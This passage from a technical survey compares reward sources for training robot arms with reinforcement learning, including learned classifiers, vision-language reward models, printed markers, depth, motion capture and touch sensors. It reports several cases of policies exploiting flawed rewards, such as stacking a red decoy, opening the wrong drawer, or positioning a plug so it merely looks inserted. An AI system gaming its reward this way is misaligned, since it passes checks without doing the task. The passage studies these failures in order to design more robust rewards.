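Other parts of the system limit the effect of classifier errors. The program crops each image to the area of interest, which removes many background objects from a fixed camera's view. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from a store of demonstrations and human corrections. The operator can take over whenever the arm goes wrong, so the arm is less likely to learn behaviour that the classifier mistakes for success.

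HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including inserting computer memory and assembling furniture. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7% success. The results show that a task-specific classifier can be accurate enough for very precise work, but they provide little evidence of how reliable it would be if the arm searched for hours without supervision.

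Testing such a classifier for reliance on colour would take only a few more minutes. The operator could collect failure images with the red mug in view, and success images with and without it, so that red no longer separates the two groups. If the task is to pick the red block instead of an otherwise identical blue one, the classifier has to use colour, but with the mug images it must also use shape.

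Recent systems vary in how they judge success. *ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps HIL-SERL's combination of demonstrations and human corrections for five tasks on a UR5e arm. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) mentions rules and learned classifiers as the two options, and uses a rule for every task. *BEE* (2026) uses masks from SAM 3 to reward a robot for aligning a cloth with a target region. A trial counts as a success if the area the two masks share exceeds 85% of the area they cover together. Since the masks determine both the reward and the reported success, an error in them could raise both.

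### Scoring a video against an instruction

HIL-SERL needs new images for every task. A vision-language model needs only a new instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", together with a video of the attempt. *TOPReward* (2026) shows how directly its output can serve as a reward. The program states that the video shows the robot completing the task, asks whether this is true, and computes

reward = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

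This has the same form as Singh and colleagues' reward, with a general model in place of the task's own classifier.

Other researchers train a model specifically to score robots. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a small set of demonstrations and used it to teach robots variations of those tasks without new demonstrations. Real two-armed robots trained this way improved fivefold over their pretrained policies.

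The largest obstacle to training these models is a shortage of failures, since most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by pairing videos of successes with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure for "clean the pot on the stove" and partial progress for putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. With human-scored attempts added, this gave 45,072 training examples with scores from 1 to 5.

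Changing the instruction should also discourage some colour shortcuts. If the same video of a red block is labelled 5 for "lift the red block" and 1 for "lift the mug", the model can't score it from the presence of red alone. The model could still confuse a red mug with a red block if the training set contains few scenes with both.

The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.665 points on 2,831 test videos, the lowest error of 22 models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics, was off by 0.906. When Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model without the artificial failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

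They then used the scores to train a WidowX arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. Training started from a pretrained policy and ran for 6,000 steps. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

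RoboReward came within two trials of the human reward on the drawer task. The other instruction was to move a brown monkey onto a yellow towel. A model could score that task correctly by checking whether something brown ended up on something yellow, unless the scene contained other objects in those colours.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar robots

Good results on one collection of videos often don't carry over to another. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, and all five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

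One of the five, *Guardian* (2025), illustrates the gap. On four test sets, three of them released with the model, it recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. In FailBench it scored 0.63.

Chen (2026) trained RoboJev, another model that judges success, on 52,598 episodes, with similar results. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on new attempts by the same model of robot. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the model it was built from (90.0%).

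Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models did well when success depended on an object visibly moving, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. No model scored above 0.60 in assembly tasks. Judging by its written reasoning, one of the best models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, which is the more dangerous way for a reward to err. One data source consists entirely of failures, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 as successes in the main comparison and 13 in a separate run with different settings.

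Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. A crop can also remove a distractor in the background, though not one beside the target.

The difficulty extends beyond robot videos. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, covering skills such as counting and tracking, and reports consistent weaknesses.

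### Changed backgrounds and wrong objects

Most published robustness tests are milder than putting a red mug beside a red target. *RARM* (2026) describes a model that estimates progress by comparing an attempt with a reference demonstration, and tests it by adding glare, a green tint or a black box to the frames of one successful attempt. The estimates still rose almost steadily. But a model that only tracked elapsed time would also have given this result, because progress in a successful attempt rises with time.

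*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) edits images without changing their progress labels. It alters small parts of the background, recolours objects other than the target, and adds or removes distractors. This teaches a model to ignore many irrelevant colours, but the editing rules forbid placing a new object next to the gripper or the target, where a lookalike would be most confusing.

The CriticHack experiments, by a different group from the HIL-SERL researchers, test this harder case. As described earlier, training with the reward model Robometer made an arm stack a nearly red decoy and open the wrong drawer more often. The experiments also show why an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the drawer problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise,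 which raised the average.

RoboReward 8B made errors similar to Robometer's. Training with it raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. A third version followed the published Robometer training recipe, which ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a set of recorded attempts, this threshold accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

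When the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the type of task but not which drawer the instruction refers to. For a robot told to reach the red block, the equivalent failure would be to reward any convincing reach towards a red object. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but wrong-drawer failures still ranked above successes.

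These findings qualify a more optimistic result from Lee and colleagues, who found in simulation that more accurate reward models generally trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Average accuracy can help in choosing between reward models, but a model with high average accuracy can still make a single mistake that the policy learns to exploit.

### What the extra generality costs

Errors in a learned reward model are harder to diagnose than errors in a colour threshold, which consists of only six numbers and whose mistakes are visible in the mask. The errors of RoboReward 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, can vary from one scene to the next for no obvious reason, and so can those of larger models. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 points on one set of robot videos to 1.37 on another.

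Delay matters less when the model only scores finished attempts. RoboReward gives one score after an episode of up to 70 steps, so it doesn't have to keep pace with the arm. But the robot gets no guidance during the attempt, and the program needs another way to end the episode early. Using several models doesn't remove the errors. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost.

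Vision-language models save the most work when a robot has to learn many tasks. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a method called VLMeg replaced the keypress that a person normally uses to report success to HIL-SERL. VLMeg used three videos of successful attempts per task, and a real Franka arm learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube with less and less human help. With RoboReward's scores instead, the arm's success rate didn't improve reliably, because RoboReward had trouble telling near-successes from real ones.

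For a single task, a small classifier can still be the better choice. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts. Three quarters of these came from policies in earlier training experiments, so the data included the kinds of mistakes that policies make during training. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of training a second starting policy with each reward.

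| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Small classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the small classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Adding Robometer to the small classifier brought no measurable benefit. The labels came from the simulator's record of which drawer moved. On a real robot, labels for the 384 attempts would have to come from a person watching them or from a sensor on the drawer.

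## Rewards from markers, depth, joint angles and touch

Some robots get their rewards from sensors such as a switch on a drawer, which gives the same reading whether the wall behind it is white or red. Others use a camera program that detects something other than colour. These methods also make errors, but a background the same colour as the object rarely causes them.

### Joint angles and a known target

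In the UR5 task by Mahmood and colleagues, the reward at each step is

R = −d

where d is the distance in metres between the fingertip and the target. The program chose the target's coordinates itself, so it only has to work out where the fingertip is. The arm reports its joint angles every 8 milliseconds, and the program adds up the links one after another, starting from the base. This calculation is called forward kinematics. For an arm with two links of lengths L₁ and L₂ moving in a plane, it is

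x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With two 40-centimetre links and joint angles of 30 and 60 degrees, the fingertip is at (0.35, 0.60). If the target is at (0.40, 0.50), the distance is 0.11 metres and the reward is −0.11. An error of 0.1 degrees in the first joint would change the calculated fingertip position by only 1.2 millimetres.

Mahmood and colleagues ran the same experiment four times. Runs with the same random seeds gave similar learning curves, even on different days and with different UR5 arms. But even with an accurate reward, the arm stopped learning altogether when they added random delays averaging 2 milliseconds to the commands sent to it.

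### A proposal for the red-circle task

The red-circle task could use a distance reward too. What follows is a proposal, not a published experiment.

Yuan and Mahmood's system already has most of the parts. One process draws the circle on the monitor, another receives the joint angles, and timestamps help to match the two. The program also needs the monitor's position relative to the arm. An experimenter could guide the arm's tip to three corners of the screen and record the joint angles at each. Forward kinematics then gives the positions of the top left corner A, the top right corner B and the bottom left corner C. If the circle's centre is a fraction u of the way across the screen and a fraction v of the way down,

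circle position = A + u(B − A) + v(C − A)

On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that measures 53 by 30 centimetres, a circle centred on pixel (1440, 270) has u = 0.75 and v = 0.25, so it is 39.8 centimetres to the right of corner A and 7.5 centimetres below it. The joint angles also give the position of the wrist camera, and the reward is minus the distance between the camera and the circle. A small penalty for pointing the camera away from the circle could replace the centre weights.

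If the camera is 40 centimetres from the circle and a red mug fills 72 fully weighted pixels, the capped red-pixel reward is at its maximum of 4, while the distance reward is −0.40. The distance reward would be the same without the mug, or if someone painted the whole wall red. With the distance reward, the policy would still have to pick out the circle in its images, but going to the mug would no longer be rewarded.

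In *Robotic Calibration Based on Haptic Feedback Improves Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025), Gavura, Vavrečka and colleagues measured how accurate such a calibration can be. They had NICO, a humanoid robot, touch a screen that recorded where its finger landed. After they located the screen from three points and measured its height at 36 more, the finger missed its targets by 1.15 centimetres on average. A small neural network trained on 250 touches reduced this to 0.58 centimetres, but it also made more large errors, probably near the edges of the screen, where it had no training data. An industrial arm like the UR5 should be more accurate.

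An error of 1 centimetre in the circle's position changes the calculated distance by at most 1 centimetre, wherever the arm is. This shifts the highest-scoring position slightly but can't move it to a mug across the room. If someone bumps the monitor, however, the reward stays highest at the circle's old position until the next calibration.

Other tasks tolerate less error in position. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019), Schoettler, Nair and colleagues had a Sawyer arm push electrical plugs into sockets. A simple controller that steered towards the known socket position inserted a D-Sub plug in every trial, but it succeeded in only 44% of trials when the given position was off by up to 1 millimetre.

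### Printed markers

The geometric reward works for the circle because the program decides where to draw it. If a person puts a bean bag on a table, the program needs a way to find it. One option is to attach a printed marker such as an AprilTag, a black-bordered square containing a grid of black and white cells. The detector described in *AprilTag* (Olson, 2011) finds edges from changes in brightness, joins them into four-sided shapes, and reads each cell as a 0 or a 1. It then compares the result with a list of valid codes. The tag's corners, its printed size and the camera's focal length give its position and orientation.

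Ordinary rooms contain many four-sided shapes, but few hold a valid code. The 36h11 family has 587 codes of 36 cells each, and any two codes differ in at least 11 cells. Counting four rotations of each code, the detector accepts 2,348 of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible patterns, so a random pattern is very unlikely to pass.

A detector can also correct errors by accepting patterns that differ from a valid code in one or two cells. This recovers tags that are unclear in the image, but it also makes the detector mistake background for tags more often. Wang (2020), in *LFTag*, counted false detections in 266,995 photographs that contained no tags. The table compares those counts with the chance calculated from the formula.

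| Tag family | Chance for a random pattern, no correction | False detections | Chance with two cells corrected | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16h5 | 1 in 546 | 2,262 | 1 in 4 | 412,243 |
| 25h9 | 1 in 240,000 | 3 | 1 in 735 | 1,430 |
| 36h11 | 1 in 29 million | 0 | 1 in 44,000 | 7 |

A reward program needs only the code on its own target, so it can reduce the chance of a false detection further by ignoring all the others. Real backgrounds contain windows and tiles, which produce simple patterns more often than chance would, so Olson excluded codes that a few rectangles could reproduce. AprilRobotics' *AprilTag 3* now recommends a larger family, 41h12. In the same photographs, this family produced no false detections without correction and three with two cells corrected.

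The choice of marker affects precision. In the main comparison in *TopoTag* (2019), only ChromaTag, a coloured marker that was sensitive to cluttered backgrounds, had a precision below 99.5%.

Missed tags are the more common problem. In the simulated range test in *LFTag*, the detector with its default resolution setting first missed a 36h11 tag when the tag was about 16 pixels wide. Motion blur and steep angles also cause the detector to miss tags. *AprilTags 3D* (2020) notes that the position error grows with distance. With a wrist camera, the tag can become too large for the frame just as the arm arrives. A fixed camera avoids this, but the arm can block its view.

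Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, used printed markers to train a four-legged robot to walk. An overhead webcam tracks one marker on the robot and another on the floor, and the reward is the distance the robot has moved in the desired direction since the previous step. If a reading is 5 millimetres too far forward, the reward is too high on that step and too low by the same amount on the next. Along a straight stretch, only the errors in the first and last readings affect the total reward. With a simple learning algorithm, the robot learned to walk at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour in all five trials.

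### Blinking lights

A light on the target can blink in a known sequence instead of showing a spatial pattern. The program looks for a point that turns on and off in that order, which a red chair doesn't do. A point that flickers at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching a 16-frame sequence, or about 1 in 4,000 if the sequence may start at any frame.

At 40 milliseconds per frame, however, the 16-frame sequence takes 0.64 seconds. One of the UR5's joints can turn 26 degrees in that time, so the light moves across the wrist camera's image and the program has to follow it. Faster cameras make this easier. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tracked LEDs on two walking robots 480 times per second with five cameras. At that rate, a 16-frame sequence would take 33 milliseconds. Reflections are harder to reject, because the light's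 reflection in a shiny surface blinks in the same order as the light.

### Filtering by depth

A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, so a program can discard red pixels at the wrong distance. With a wrist camera, the right distance changes as the arm moves, so the program has to combine the depth with the joint angles to find each pixel's position in the room. In the red-circle task, it could keep only red pixels within 2 centimetres of the monitor's surface and inside its edges. That would remove a red mug 10 centimetres in front of the screen, but not a red square displayed on it.

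A depth sensor may need a target to sit some distance in front of its background. *LiDARTag* (2019) describes markers for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A marker mounted on a wall must sit more than √2/4 of its width in front of the wall, so a 20-centimetre marker needs a gap of just over 7 centimetres. A depth filter wouldn't help with a flat red target on a red wall, because there is no gap between them. Many depth cameras also can't measure very close objects, which is awkward when the goal is to bring the camera close to the target.

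### Motion capture

Motion capture systems locate reflective markers with several infrared cameras. *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies* (Schwab, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) used a Vicon system to compute the reward for the ball-in-a-cup task described earlier. The system tracked the ball and cup to within a millimetre, about 100 times per second.

Such accuracy depends on a clear view of the markers. In another ball-in-a-cup experiment, described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the ball carried 15 flat markers. The software sometimes detected reflections on the ball as markers, which caused small position errors, and it lost the ball when the cup hid it. The tracking served only as input to a policy trained in simulation. If it were used to compute a reward, losing the ball near the cup would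 be a serious problem, because that is where the program has to determine whether the arm has caught it. Counting a missing ball as a failure would leave real catches unrewarded. Using the ball's last known position could reward the arm after the ball had bounced out.

### Touch and electrical contact

In the block-lifting task, the main reward depended on the gripper's touch sensor, which the robot couldn't activate by hiding coloured pixels. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate progress from touch alone. Sensors on both fingers record how their surfaces deform, and the network learns from successful and failed attempts. Adding this estimate to the reward raised a real arm's success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%.

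The background doesn't affect readings from touch sensors in the fingers, but those readings give little information about which object the fingers are holding. A network trained on placing a box also helped an arm learn to place a can. This transfer between objects is useful, but it suggests that a firm grip on the wrong object could also earn reward.

For some tasks, a sensor can measure the goal directly. Schoettler and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when a USB plug made a live electrical connection and 0 otherwise. They also tried a reward based on how closely a greyscale camera image matched a photograph of the finished insertion. With that reward, the arm sometimes moved the plug down in front of or behind the socket, which looked similar to a finished insertion from the camera's position but would have earned 0 under the electrical reward.

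Even when a reward is correct, the robot has to be able to reach it. With the electrical reward alone, two standard learning algorithms succeeded in only 16% and 44% of 25 test insertions. Success rose to 100% when the arm also learned from human demonstrations, and to 88% and 100% when the algorithms only had to correct a simple hand-written controller. The researchers could detect a connection automatically only for the USB plug, not for the other two. Faulty wiring would also cause errors, because a broken wire would leave successful insertions undetected and a short circuit can register as a success.

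### Requiring two signals

A program can demand that two detectors agree before it gives a reward. Suppose a colour detector reports success in 5% of the cases where there is none and misses 10% of real successes, while a touch detector has rates of 2% and 5%. If their errors are independent, requiring both gives

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

false negative rate = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

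In the earlier example, where the arm is at the goal on 2 of every 100 steps, requiring both signals cuts false rewards from about 4.9 to 0.1 per 100 steps, and real ones only from 1.8 to 1.7.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps less when both fail for the same reason. If two colour cameras each have a false positive rate of 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in 0.25% of cases. If the same mug triggers both in 4% of cases, the combined rate is still about 4%. The two-camera reward in the block experiment has this weakness when the background matches the target colour in both views.

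Training can also make errors that seemed independent occur together. An arm moving at random rarely grips the mug while the mug is in view, but an arm that is learning can come to do both at once and collect the reward every time. Touch therefore works better when combined with a signal that identifies the object, such as a coded marker, than with colour.

Wu and colleagues added weighted touch and visual rewards to the task reward, and the combination improved learning further. Unlike requiring both signals, adding them doesn't filter out false positives, because either one can raise the reward without the other.

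### Sensors for training only

Extra sensors are less of a drawback if the robot needs them only while it learns. In the experiment by Schwab and colleagues, some policies received the ball's position from the motion capture system, while others received only images from two ordinary cameras and data from the arm itself. The position-based policies learned faster and produced useful experience for the image-based ones. In simulation, learning from images alone took about eight times as long as learning from positions, but training both together cut this to about twice.

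The image-based policy took about 28 hours to train on the real robot. It then caught the ball in all 300 test episodes without using motion capture data.

The sensor can't be removed after training if the policy's input depends on it. The Open Ant's webcam supplies the robot's heading to the policy as well as the reward, so the robot still needs it. Less obviously, if the policy's camera can see a printed marker on the target, the policy may learn to rely on the marker and fail once someone removes it. Putting the marker where only a second camera can see it avoids this.

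The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it needs | What fools it | Does it resist a same-coloured background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and a known target | Calibration, and a target whose position the program knows | A monitor or target that someone has moved | Yes |
| Printed coded marker | A marker on the target and a clear view of it | Blur, steep angles, covered markers, a second copy of the tag | Yes |
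| Blinking light | A powered light and preferably a fast camera | Reflections of the light, movement during the sequence | Yes |
| Colour with a depth filter | A depth camera and calibration | Shiny surfaces, matching colour at the target's distance | Only if the background is at a different distance |
| Motion capture | Several special cameras and markers on the objects | Stray reflections, hidden markers | Yes |
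| Touch | Sensors in the gripper | A firm grip on the wrong object | Yes |
| Electrical connection | A circuit that the task completes | Broken wires, short circuits | Yes |
| Colour and touch together | A camera and touch sensors | Gripping a wrong object of the target's colour | Yes, unless the arm touches something while the background is in view |
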